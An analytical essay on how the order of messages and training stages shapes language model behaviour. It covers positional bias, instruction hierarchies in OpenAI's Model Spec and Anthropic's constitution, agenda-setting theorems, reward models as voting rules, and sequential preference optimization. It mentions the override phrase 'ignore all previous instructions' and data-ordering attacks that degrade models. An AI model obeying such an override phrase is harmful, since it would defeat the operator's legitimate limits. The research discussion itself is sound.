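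Studies of long inputs had disagreed about whether models neglect the middle. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that this depends on how much of the model's context window the input fills. They tested six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed a short passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text that filled between 6% and 100% of the window, then asked yes-or-no questions about it. The passage stated the answers to some questions, such as whether Julie is younger than Julian, while other questions required the model to combine two statements.

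The researchers measured primacy and recency as accuracy for the beginning and the end, respectively, minus accuracy for the middle. When the input filled less than about half the window, both were positive, so accuracy was lowest in the middle. Beyond that point, primacy fell steeply and turned negative on the questions with stated answers. Recency grew up to the halfway point and then levelled off. In a full window, Llama-3-70B did best with the passage at the end and worst with it at the beginning.

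Most of the position effect on the harder questions came from failing to find the facts. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of them correctly when it had also answered the matching simple question correctly, but only 38% when it hadn't. Accuracy in the first group depended much less on position. (A model can guess a yes-or-no answer, so some of the apparent successes at finding facts were luck, and the true gap may be wider.)

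All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may retain the beginning of a conversation better. If they don't, businesses have a problem, because the system prompt comes first, which is a good position in a short conversation but becomes a bad one as the conversation grows.

Very long conversations create a different kind of order effect. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the model's context window, OpenAI's software drops part of it, with priority given to keeping the newest and most relevant text. The user may not know what was dropped. A dropped instruction has no influence, even if the model uses text equally well wherever it appears in the window.

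### Finding an instruction and obeying it

These experiments test whether a model can retrieve a noun or use a fact that nothing else in the text contradicts, not whether it obeys instructions. A model that receives two incompatible instructions has to both find them and choose between them, and it could have opposite biases in the two tasks.

Suppose that a model finds an early instruction 80% of the time and a late one 95% of the time, independently of each other. It finds both in 76% of conversations, only the late one in 19%, only the early one in 4% and neither in 1%. What it does overall depends mainly on how it chooses when it has found both:

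| Choice when the model finds both | Follows the early instruction (%) | Follows the late instruction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either, with equal chance | 42 | 57 |
| Always the early one | 80 | 19 |
| Always the late one | 4 | 95 |

Models with the same recency effect in memory can show anything from strong primacy to strong recency in behaviour, because behaviour also depends on which instruction the model chooses to follow. Developers influence that choice by training models to treat some messages as more authoritative than others. Poor memory for the beginning of the context window does limit how often a model can obey a system prompt, since it can hardly follow an instruction it fails to find. But we can't predict from memory alone how often a model will follow the nurse's request over the pharmacy chain's.

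A proper test would present two conflicting instructions in both orders, keeping the wording and the distance to the question the same. It would also check how well the model follows each instruction on its own and whether it can repeat both when asked. If the model can repeat an instruction that it didn't follow, forgetting doesn't explain the failure. Conflicts between a system prompt and a user are especially easy to misread, because the system prompt usually comes first. A model that follows the system prompt might be responding to its rank or to its position, and only a test that varies them separately can show which. With several users, the researcher would have to swap the names as well as the messages.

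An early mistake by the model can also affect its later answers. Suppose the nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, the model gives the figure for children, and she then asks how many tablets that makes. The wrong figure is now part of the text from which the model computes its next answer. Since consistent text is common in the training data, the model may well build on the figure instead of correcting it. This would be a primacy effect that no principal intended. Starting a new conversation would remove the error, whereas an error learned in training would remain. The recall experiments can't show how often such errors persist, because the model gets each question only once and never gets a wrong answer back as input.

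### Which message prevails under developers' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) sets out a chain of command with five levels, from highest to lowest: OpenAI's fixed rules, OpenAI's system messages, businesses' instructions, users' messages, and guidelines that context alone can override. The model's own earlier replies, the output of its tools and any quoted text have no authority by default. The mistaken dose therefore has no authority, however early it appeared.

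OpenAI tells the model to gather every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflicts with a higher-level one, seems to be a mistake, or is "superseded by an instruction in a later message at the same level". Order therefore settles conflicts only within a level. If the pharmacy chain's prompt limits answers to the dose on the packet, the nurse can't override that with a later message, even one that tells the model to ignore all previous instructions. But if she asks for a table and then for plain sentences, she should get plain sentences.

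Even within a level, a later message doesn't always override an earlier one. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, sums up the rule as "Explicit > Implicit, then Later > Earlier". An explicit request for metric units would therefore still apply after a later message that mentions ounces in passing. When it's unclear whether a user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants the model to lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, while considering cues such as the time between messages.

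OpenAI has since revised the document. The company's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry announces a change to the rule about later messages, though both mention small edits without listing them. The choice of authority levels determines where order can matter. Before an update in September 2025, OpenAI's fixed rules and its system messages had the same authority. The update put the fixed rules higher, so a conflict between them no longer depends on which came later.

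These rules describe what OpenAI wants from its models, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October version that its production models did not yet fully follow them. OpenAI has published 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. That averages fewer than three prompts per clause, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a model handles one type of conflict across many wordings and positions.

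Askell and Carlsmith rely more on judgement in the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Claude should look for "the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want" and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Authority also depends on the subject. Businesses may make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, and users may decide "things within their own life and purview". For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should still try to fix it that way. On this approach, Claude should first establish whether the sender of a later message is entitled to decide the matter.

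### Revising and overriding

Someone *revises* an instruction when they replace their own earlier one, and *overrides* an instruction when they replace someone else's. A rule that favours the latest message treats both the same way, but the reasons for the rule apply mostly to revisions.

When the nurse asks for a table and then for plain sentences, her second message is better evidence of what she wants now, because she knows what she asked for before and has probably seen the result. Nobody else is worse off for the change, and the model would be treating her badly if it held her to a request she had withdrawn. Order dependence isn't a fault here, since she should get a table if she asks for it last.

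The latest instruction does not always take precedence. A student might ask the model to give only hints and to refuse if they later beg for the solution. Giving in to the later plea would defeat the purpose of the earlier instruction. A later message may also be a mistake, or come from someone else who has picked up the user's phone.

When the messages come from different principals, their order is usually no evidence of who should prevail. The later person may have typed more slowly or started work an hour later, or the application may place their text lower down. If they haven't read the earlier message, they aren't deliberately disagreeing with it.

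Order sometimes matters between people because a handover or an agreed rule gives it authority. A nurse who takes over a shift may be entitled to change the previous nurse's instructions, and people sharing a printer may accept first come, first served. In these cases, the time of a message only determines how the handover or rule applies.

### Two nurses and one card

Suppose two nurses, Amira and Ben, share a conversation with an assistant that is preparing a painkiller dosage card for their ward. They have equal standing, and nobody has told the assistant who decides. Amira asks for the card to include the conditions that lower the maximum dose. Ben asks for only the maximum dose, because he thinks people misread crowded cards. Neither reads the other's message before writing, and the ward will print one card.

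| How the assistant settles it | Amira writes first | Ben writes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the latest message | Dose only | Dose and conditions |
| Follow the first message | Dose and conditions | Dose only |
| Ask them to agree | What they agree on | What they agree on |

OpenAI's rule compares the levels of messages, and both nurses write at the user level. Read literally, it would produce the first row, so the nurse who wrote second would decide what the ward prints. The result would depend only on the order in which the principals wrote, since the nurses want the same things in both columns. A careful assistant might still avoid this by noticing that the requests come from different people. It could suggest a compromise, such as the dose in large print on the front and the conditions on the back, or ask the nurses to settle the matter. Under Anthropic's constitution, it would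 be natural to ask, because the card falls within both nurses' work.

Following the latest message also gives the nurses a reason to delay. Once Ben knows the rule, he can wait for Amira to write and then repeat his request, and she can do the same to him. Whoever writes last before the card goes to the printer gets their way, so the person who sets the printing deadline has a good deal of control. Following the first message would instead make the nurses race to write first.

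The assistant can respect revisions without giving either nurse this advantage. It can take each nurse's latest request as their current one, then deal with the two current requests without regard to which came later. If Amira and Ben each send two messages, there are six ways to interleave them while keeping each person's own messages in order. All six should lead to the same card, as long as the nurses don't react to each other's messages. If the latest message always won, Amira would get her way in three of the six and Ben in the other three. But if Ben writes "Amira and I have talked, and we want the dose only" after Amira's request, he is reporting an agreement, and that should settle the question unless she objects.

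All this requires the assistant to distinguish between the two people. If the application sends every message under the single role of "user", Ben's request looks as if Amira has changed her mind. Adding names to the text helps, but Ben could type a line that appears to come from her, so the application has to attach the names itself. Its developer has even more control over the order. OpenAI's programming interface lets businesses send a model any sequence of messages, including replies that the model never wrote. The developer of the ward's application could therefore always place Ben's messages after Amira's, regardless of when each nurse wrote them.

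## Do the agenda theorems apply to training?

In the nurses' conversation, whoever placed the messages could decide what the ward printed. A developer has similar control over the whole training pipeline. Under McKelvey's theorem, an agenda setter can lead sincere voters, by majority rule, from almost any policy to almost any other. If training a model were enough like passing a series of motions, a developer could reach almost any behaviour with majority support at every step.

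That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Each training stage replaces the current model, as a winning motion replaces the status quo.
2. A stage takes effect only if a majority prefers the new model to the old one.
3. The group's preferences over the model's behaviour form cycles.
4. Options that the group has discarded do not return.
5. One party sets the order and knows what everyone prefers.

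### Does a stage replace the model?

Each training stage overwrites the model's parameters and the next stage starts from the result, much as a committee's next vote starts from the current status quo. But a committee adopts a motion whole, so the referral is the same whether it has beaten the packet answer or the full answer. A training stage usually moves the model only part of the way towards what a principal wants, so where the model ends up depends on where it started. In the HH-RLHF experiment by Bhandari and colleagues, models trained on both objectives were quite different from models trained only on the last one.

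We can keep the analogy by treating whole models, rather than sources of data, as the options. Each model is a point in a space of possible behaviours, and each training stage moves from one point to another. But changing the order of the stages creates different intermediate models, so it changes the options as well as their order. Results about fixed lists of options, such as the fast algorithms for finding a winning agenda, therefore don't apply directly. The relevant theorems are those about an agenda setter who writes her own proposals.

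Even then, many preference stages penalise departures from a reference model, which discourages large moves. Feld and colleagues showed that banning large changes greatly slows an agenda setter who is moving policy away from the centre. A penalty is weaker than a ban, but it should also slow the agenda setter.

### Does a majority approve each stage?

In an ordinary pipeline, the developer runs each stage without a vote, and the model changes. Suppose the model currently gives the referral, and the principals have the cyclic preferences from the original painkiller example. A committee could not replace the referral directly with the packet answer, because the safety team and the nurse both prefer the referral. But if the developer trains the model on the pharmacy chain's examples, the model still moves towards the packet answer.

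The difference matters most when there is a Condorcet winner. In the version where the nurse dislikes the referral most, the packet answer beats both alternatives, so it wins under every amendment agenda if members vote sincerely. Training does not guarantee this result. If each stage completely replaced the previous one, the model would give the referral whenever the safety team's stage came last, although two of the three principals prefer the packet answer.

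Ordinary training is therefore more like a game in which the parties move one after another than a majority vote. A developer may have more power over such a sequence than a chair has over a committee, because the developer needs neither a voting cycle nor anyone's approval. The relevant evidence for that power comes from experiments on how much of what a model learns in one training stage survives a later one, not from the agenda theorems.

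A defender of the analogy could cite the votes in preference training, but those votes don't decide whether the resulting model should replace the previous one. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit rules for aggregating preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many developers reduce the annotators' verdicts on each pair of answers to a majority verdict before training. In both cases, the annotators choose only between two answers to a prompt.

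### When evaluators approve each checkpoint

The analogy is much closer if evaluators compare each new *checkpoint*, or saved copy of the model, with the current one, and the developer keeps the new one only if a majority prefers it. A company would follow this procedure if it released an update whenever most of its testers preferred it to the current version. *S-SPPO* (2026) uses a partly similar method, in which each training round continues from the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a held-out set of prompts. However, a single small judge model decides the comparisons, so there is only one voter.

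The council example shows what could go wrong in training. Suppose three evaluators judge answers on detail and caution, both measured as changes from a base model. Their ideal points are those of the council members, (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5), and the current model is at (3, 2). The developer offers checkpoints at (3, −1.9), (−3, 1.7) and (8.6, 8.6) in turn. Each beats the model before it by two votes to one, but all three evaluators like the last one less than the model they started with. This is an inference from McKelvey's theorem, not an experimental result.

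In practice, the evaluators would have to notice very small improvements. The first new checkpoint is only about 0.05 closer to the ideals of the two evaluators who support it. Suppose an evaluator's log-odds of preferring the new checkpoint's answer to a prompt equal the reduction in distance. Each supporter would then prefer the new answer 51.4% of the time. A supporter would need to judge about 3,600 prompts to have a 95% chance of preferring the new checkpoint on most of them.

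People may be better than this at telling versions apart. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave each model a score and checked how well the scores predicted 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied. An effect of that size would roughly halve the number of prompts in the example. But people called a tie in 44% of votes between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models.

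How the developer counts the votes could matter more. In one definition that Halpern and colleagues describe, a model is preferred to another if it wins more than half of all comparisons, averaged over people and prompts. This reflects how consistently each evaluator prefers a model, while a committee vote counts only which model each evaluator prefers overall. In the example, the third evaluator would prefer the first new checkpoint's answer only 2% of the time. The checkpoint would win a committee vote two to one, but it would lose when comparisons are pooled because its average across the three evaluators is 35%. Pooling therefore blocks this sequence, which relies on small gains for two evaluators and a large loss for the third, but it can still produce cycles in other cases.

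The developer would also need to be able to train a model that behaves as the plan requires. The last move in the example is by far the longest, at 13.5 units, and a training run might not be able to make it. If the evaluators also compared the last checkpoint with the original model, they would unanimously reject the checkpoint.

### Do preferences over behaviour form cycles?

A cycle among some of the options is not enough to give an agenda setter power. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) gives an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them. The fourth answer is a Condorcet winner, so it would win under any amendment agenda if voters were sincere. It is therefore more useful to ask how often there is no Condorcet winner than how often there is a cycle.

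In theory, cycles should be common when there are many possible answers. Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator's ranking is random, with some answers more popular than others within fixed limits. As the number of answers grows, the probability of a cycle approaches one and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of answers to a prompt, but many of them will be close variants. If a cycle involves only three wordings of the same referral, a developer has no reason to control which one wins.

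The share of real votes with a Condorcet winner varies widely. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in 99.63% of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, but in only 73.62% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports one in 86% of its elections overall, but in only 37% of its city rankings. Another 8% of its elections had an option that tied at least one head-to-head contest and lost none, so ties explain part of the shortfall. We therefore can't assume that a result from political elections also holds for judgments about chatbot answers.

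The closest human data on AI models come from Chatbot Arena. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, looked for a *cyclic component* in votes on 32 models, meaning the part of the log-odds pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. It made up 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where cycles arose only by chance. The excess was unlikely to be luck, but it was small. It also doesn't establish that any majorities formed a cycle, because preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive (*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, 2024).

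The results from Bakshi and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. Their correction for related models multiplies the difference between two scores by a positive number, which changes the size of a majority but not which model wins it. More flexible statistical models that allow cycles were almost no better at predicting new votes. Since these data include votes between versions of the same model, they are the best available evidence on checkpoint approval, and they show little sign of cycles. But Arena votes combine many kinds of prompt, and quality differences that most people agree on could hide disagreements about values. Evaluators chosen because they disagree about how cautious a model should be might produce more cycles.

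AI judges are often inconsistent about individual answers. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older OpenAI models compare answers from several groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4–8% of prompts, most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21–23%. But when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

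A single judge can produce a Condorcet cycle, just as a committee can. *ELSPR* (2025) describes a judge that compares answers on three qualities and prefers whichever is better on at least two. Its preferences can form a cycle even if it ranks the answers consistently on each quality. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly traces cycles in a model's choices to a mixture of several orderings, each consistent.

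Cycles can also appear when performance measures take the place of voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares models on measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output. In 51 of 57 exam subjects, at least one set of three measures produced a majority cycle among three models. The search covered every set of three from six measures, which made a cycle easier to find. Still, a developer who kept a new checkpoint whenever it did better on most measures could end up back at the performance they started with.

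*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) created its cyclic test data by switching criteria between comparisons, for example judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. A model that predicts these data well can represent cycles, but its success isn't evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

### Why a reward score cannot represent a cycle

If a majority prefers X to Y, a reward that represents the majority must score X higher than Y. In a cycle, Y must also score higher than Z, and Z higher than X. X would then have to score higher than itself, which is impossible. Liu and colleagues also prove that if there are no ties and no cycles, some set of scores agrees with every majority.

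The standard Bradley–Terry model is stricter, because the log-odds between two answers must equal the difference between their scores. Xing shows that the log-odds around any loop of answers must therefore add up to zero. In the painkiller committee's cycle, each answer beats the next with two-thirds of the votes, so each comparison has log-odds of ln 2 and the log-odds around the loop add up to about 2.1, not zero.

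Training still produces scores when three answers form a perfectly balanced cycle. Each answer wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, so the best-fitting scores are equal. With equal scores, preference training at its exact optimum leaves the reference model's probabilities unchanged, so whichever answer earlier training made most likely stays most likely.

If the margins differ, the fitted scores rank the answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, this ranking follows each answer's average share of the vote against the candidates in the data. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the referral to the packet answer, 70% prefer the packet answer to the full answer, and 55% prefer the full answer to the referral. If the three answers appear equally often, each one's average share against the other two is as follows.

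| Answer | Average share of votes (%) | Rank by reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packet answer | 55.0 | 1 |
| Referral | 52.5 | 2 |
| Full answer | 42.5 | 3 |

Any ranking must contradict at least one of the three majorities. This one contradicts two, because it puts the packet answer above the referral and the referral above the full answer.

Reward scores can contradict a majority preference even without a cycle. In an example adapted from Xing, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A is the Condorcet winner, but B gets the highest score because it wins a higher average share of its comparisons, 64% against A's 60%.

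Fitting one score to all the comparisons at once turns a cycle into a ranking before the language model changes, so a developer hoping to exploit the cycle has no series of pairwise votes to arrange within the stage. Data cleaning can remove cycles even earlier. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects cyclic labels, or gives them less weight, when they contradict a reward model based on human-checked data. Cycles could still matter between stages if different stages compared different pairs of answers.

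Some preference models can represent cycles directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a cyclic part to the usual score. This improved a two-billion-parameter model's results on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 1.23%. The gain is small, but the test was not designed to measure how often preferences cycle.

### Do discarded options stay discarded?

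Under the amendment procedure, an option that loses a vote is eliminated. Training rarely removes a behaviour so completely. In ACLArena, for example, a search score collapsed after one stage and partly recovered after a later one that didn't train search. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) retained preference data from earlier rounds to reduce the risk that new versions of the model would return to past bad behaviour. Developers can also keep old checkpoints and go back to them.

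These facts undermine the analogy with a fixed list of options, but McKelvey's theorem doesn't require that discarded options stay discarded. The setter only needs to be able to stop when policy reaches her target, which a developer can do by releasing the model, at least until the next update. The end date matters more when voters are farsighted. In the model by Ali and colleagues, a setter with unlimited rounds does no better than one with a single round. If evaluators expect endless updates, they have reason to reject a checkpoint that would lead to something worse, but this protects them only if they have a vote and look ahead.

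### How much control does the developer have?

Technical constraints and cost determine much of the order. Pretraining comes first because the other stages need a model that can already write, and it is far too expensive to repeat for every sequence. Supervised fine-tuning usually precedes reinforcement learning, also for technical reasons. The four later stages in the Apertus table could run in 24 orders, but only six if supervised fine-tuning has to come first. Users always give their instructions after training.

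Within these limits, the developer can choose the order of the stages. Olmo 3 puts DPO before reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 does the reverse. The developer also chooses the reference model, the learning rate and the length of each stage, which can determine whether order matters.

Predicting the effect of an order is harder. Sweeney's method did about as well as guessing with AdamW, an optimizer that developers commonly use. Trial and error takes many runs because results vary randomly between them. If each order needed the 65 or so runs that Sweeney estimated for a data mixture, comparing the six possible Apertus orders would take 390 runs.

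The developer doesn't have to predict everything in advance, because it can test the model after each stage, discard a bad result and choose the next stage based on what it finds. The developer is like the agenda setter who chooses each proposal as she goes, except that it doesn't need anyone's approval.

The developer may also know less about the principals' preferences than its data suggest. It has many comparisons between model outputs, but these do not directly show how people would rank whole models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some annotators make up a preference on the spot or answer without having one. An agenda based on such answers could fail when the same people judge the finished model.

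One party does not necessarily control every step of training. A business that fine-tunes an open model adds a stage after the original developer's. Even within a single training run, different people may control the storage and software that deliver the data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that this could be a security problem, because reordering data can damage a model even when the data itself is unchanged.

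In tests on small image and text classifiers, changing only the order of the training batches lowered one image classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to 78–80%. Regrouping the same examples into different batches lowered it to 26–31%. Batch order barely affected a news classifier, but regrouping its examples lowered its accuracy by as much as 34 percentage points.

The effect of order varied in more recent experiments without an attacker, from decisive in LeDoux's small network to slight in the language models that Sweeney and Tamine and colleagues tested. These experiments don't show that language models are safe from an adversary who searches for the most harmful order. Damaging a model is also easier than steering it to a particular principal's preferred answer, because many different failures count as damage.

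### Choosing what to include

Controlling the order of training stages is different from controlling which people, data and answers enter training. Conitzer and colleagues ask which people should judge a model's outputs, which alternatives they should compare and what criteria they should use. A developer can change the result through any of these choices without changing the order of the stages.

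When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. There may be good reasons to remove unreliable answers, but whoever sets the threshold for removal also influences what the model learns to treat as harmful.

The mix of candidate answers can also change which one wins. In the example with unequal margins, the packet answer had the highest score when all three answers appeared equally often. Suppose the developer instead samples candidates so that half are versions of the packet answer and a quarter are versions of each of the others. If annotators are evenly split between versions of the same answer, the referral's average share becomes 53.8% and the packet answer's 52.5%. The referral now comes first because it beats the packet answer and is compared with it more often.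 The annotators' preferences and the order of training are unchanged. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models make this problem especially likely because they produce many near-copies of the same answer.

Leaving out a stage can matter more than moving it. The larger Apertus model never had the charter stage, so reordering its other stages could not have given it the judge's feedback under the charter.

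## Methods that reduce dependence on order

A developer can make the order of training matter less by gathering every principal's preferences first and combining them in a single stage, or by keeping separate stages and limiting how much each one undoes the effects of earlier ones. A single stage leaves no sequence to choose, but someone still has to decide how much weight each principal gets. Limits on later stages protect the earlier principals, which can create a new order effect.

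### Pooled training

In pooled training, the developer shuffles all the principals' data together, so no principal's data comes last. Each training step then follows, on average, a weighted sum of the principals' gradients. In the one-parameter example, where A wanted 1 and B wanted −1, pooled training settles at −0.5.

That result doesn't depend on order, but it isn't neutral. It is closer to B's target only because B's loss is three times as steep as A's. Counting A's examples three times would move the result to 0, and there is no mathematical reason to consider either weighting fairer.

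When a developer pools examples from several principals, each principal's weight by default depends on how many examples it supplies. Suppose the safety team supplies 1,000 examples of its referral and the pharmacy chain supplies 10,000 of its packet answer. At the optimum of supervised fine-tuning on the pooled set, the model gives the referral about 9% of the time and the packet answer about 91%. The developer could instead weight the two principals equally, or weight them by how many people they represent or by what they know about medicines. The choice of weights is easier to overlook when the training data are comparisons between answers. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, notes that the result then also depends on which pairs of answers the developer samples and which annotators judge them.

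Pooling is also limited to stages that share a training method. Supervised fine-tuning still has to come before reinforcement learning, for the reasons given earlier.

### Choosing a rule for combining preferences

Once the developer has pooled the comparisons, the reward model acts as a voting rule. If it can give every answer its own score, it ranks answers by their average share of the vote, so adding near-copies of an answer can change the ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives an answer less weight when many others resemble it. The scores then stay almost the same when someone adds another near-copy, but the developer has to decide how to measure resemblance.

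Real reward models can't score each answer independently, because they use the same parameters to score every answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study a simple case they call *linear social choice*. Each answer has a list of known features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Training can change only the weights, and no choice of weights can produce some rankings.

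Ge and colleagues prove that the standard loss and a wide family of similar losses can then fail two basic tests. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority verdicts on pairs of answers form a ranking, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the reward must reproduce it.

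We can put their counterexample in terms of detail and clarity. Three answers differ widely in detail, and each has a near-copy. Most annotators like detail but care much more about clarity, while the rest only want less detail. The near-copy of the least detailed answer is slightly less detailed and slightly clearer. Everyone prefers it to the original, the majority because it is clearer and the minority because it is less detailed. But the widely spaced answers dominate the loss, so the fitted reward favors detail and gives clarity almost no weight. It therefore ranks the original above the copy that everyone prefers.

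A developer could record only which answer the majority prefers in each pair. This makes majority consistency achievable, but Ge and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, no rule limited to that information can guarantee Pareto optimality, which requires never ranking an answer above one that everyone prefers to it. Their own rule satisfies both properties. It counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some set of weights could put there and chooses the one with the most wins. Ge and colleagues show that this can be computed efficiently, but they did not train a language model with it. The rule also doesn't resolve the painkiller committee's cycle, because each answer there beats exactly one other and the rule has to break the tie arbitrarily.

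No voting rule can recover information that the comparisons leave out. Halpern and colleagues consider a choice between an answer worth 2 to everyone and an answer worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. Someone who cares about equality would choose the first. But if each annotator makes one comparison, the votes split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared which answer won. Under some conditions, asking each annotator for two comparisons is enough to tell these cases apart, and it takes little extra work.

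### A lottery over a cycle

When majority preferences form a cycle, a rule that picks a single winner has to favour one option arbitrarily. A *maximal lottery* instead gives each option a probability. If we draw one option from it and one from any other lottery, then on average at least as many people prefer the first option as prefer the second.

In the painkiller cycle, the referral X beats the packet answer Y, Y beats the full answer Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. The maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. Against any single answer, it wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time and selects that same answer the rest of the time. Any other lottery loses to at least one answer. For example, a lottery that picks X half the time and Y and Z a quarter each loses to Z. The table compares the maximal lottery with sincere voting under the amendment procedure.

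| Agenda | Winner by successive votes | Maximal lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X, Y, Z | Z | One third each |
| Y, Z, X | X | One third each |
| Z, X, Y | Y | One third each |

With unequal majorities, the lottery can differ sharply from the usual reward. In the last section's cycle with majorities of 60%, 70% and 55%, the reward ranked the packet answer first. In a three-way cycle, each option's share of the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two. The referral therefore gets 4/7, the full answer 2/7 and the packet answer 1/7. The packet answer's high reward came mostly from its 70% win over the full answer, which doesn't increase its share of the lottery.

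*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards such a lottery without fitting a reward model. Two versions of the model play a game in which each scores when people would prefer its answer. At equilibrium, no rival can beat the model more than half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

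Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, compared the lottery method with ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward model. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, the model trained with the lottery method named red, green and blue about a third of the time each. With ordinary training, it named green every time, although the preferences did not favour any colour overall.

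In another test, three of five simulated people ranked the colours blue, red, green, and the other two ranked them red, green, blue. The lottery method chose blue, the majority's favourite. Ordinary training chose red, because red wins 7 pairwise votes and blue wins 6. When the researchers removed green, ordinary training switched to blue. An agenda setter who can add or drop a losing option could therefore change the winner without changing the order. These tests used one prompt and one-word answers, so they confirm the theory but are weak evidence about long answers to varied questions.

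A lottery treats the options alike only in its probabilities, so a third of the nurses who ask about the painkiller would still get the referral. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the lottery always gives that answer, and the other 49% never get the one they prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes aligning the model in proportion to the share of the population that holds each preference. Order can also affect the result again if the developer penalises departures from a reference model that earlier stages produced.

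### Protecting earlier stages

The other strategy keeps the stages but constrains the later ones. Suppose a stage may not make any earlier objective worse. In the one-parameter example, A's stage takes the model to 1, and it stays there because any step towards B's target would worsen A's objective. If B goes first, the model stays at −1. The gap between the two orders is still 2. The rule favours the first principal as completely as ordinary training to convergence favours the last.

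Practical methods are less strict. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, add a term to DPO. For the second stage, the loss on each pair of answers is

−log σ(βφ₂ − αβφ₁)

Here φ₂ is how much the second stage has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one, and φ₁ is how much the first stage raised them for the same pair. σ turns log-odds into a probability, and α sets the strength of the protection. If the two principals agree about a pair, φ₁ is positive and the pair has more influence on training, while a pair they disagree about has less.

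Lou and colleagues derive the model that does best under this method (SPO). It is proportional to π₁(y) · exp([αR₁(y) + R₂(y)]/β), where π₁ is the model after the first stage and R₁ and R₂ are the two principals' rewards. Since π₁ is itself proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R₁(y)/β), the result is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp([(1 + α)R₁(y) + R₂(y)]/β)

SPO weights the first principal's reward by 1 + α and the second's by 1. Plain DPO stages of this kind give the same result in either order at their exact optimum, so SPO introduces an order effect. In the painkiller example with rewards, plain stages made the referral 57% likely in either order. With α = 0.1, the value in Lou and colleagues' main experiments, it is 61% likely if the safety team goes first and 56% if the pharmacy chain does. With α = 0.5, the figures are 73% and 51%. The first principal's advantage grows with more stages. With four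 stages and α = 0.1, the same algebra gives the principals weights of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, in order.

In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and in that case SPO corrects a real problem. Lou and colleagues trained a model in four stages, each favoring answers with a different marker. The markers didn't conflict, so the model could meet all four preferences by including every marker. The table shows how often each marker appeared in the final model's answers.

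| Method | Marker 1 (%) | Marker 2 (%) | Marker 3 (%) | Marker 4 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sequential DPO | 10.7 | 1.3 | 0 | 99.7 |
| SPO | 98.0 | 77.7 | 64.7 | 83.3 |

Plain DPO showed an extreme recency effect. SPO kept all the markers in use, and the first marker did best.

When objectives conflict, protecting an earlier one can weaken a later one. In one experiment, Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, on data altered to make the two conflict. A judge model preferred the seven-billion-parameter SPO model's answers to those of plain sequential DPO on about 80% of helpfulness questions, but on only about 41% of harmlessness questions. With 13 billion parameters, SPO did better on both, because the plain DPO model had collapsed into giving extremely simple, harmless replies.

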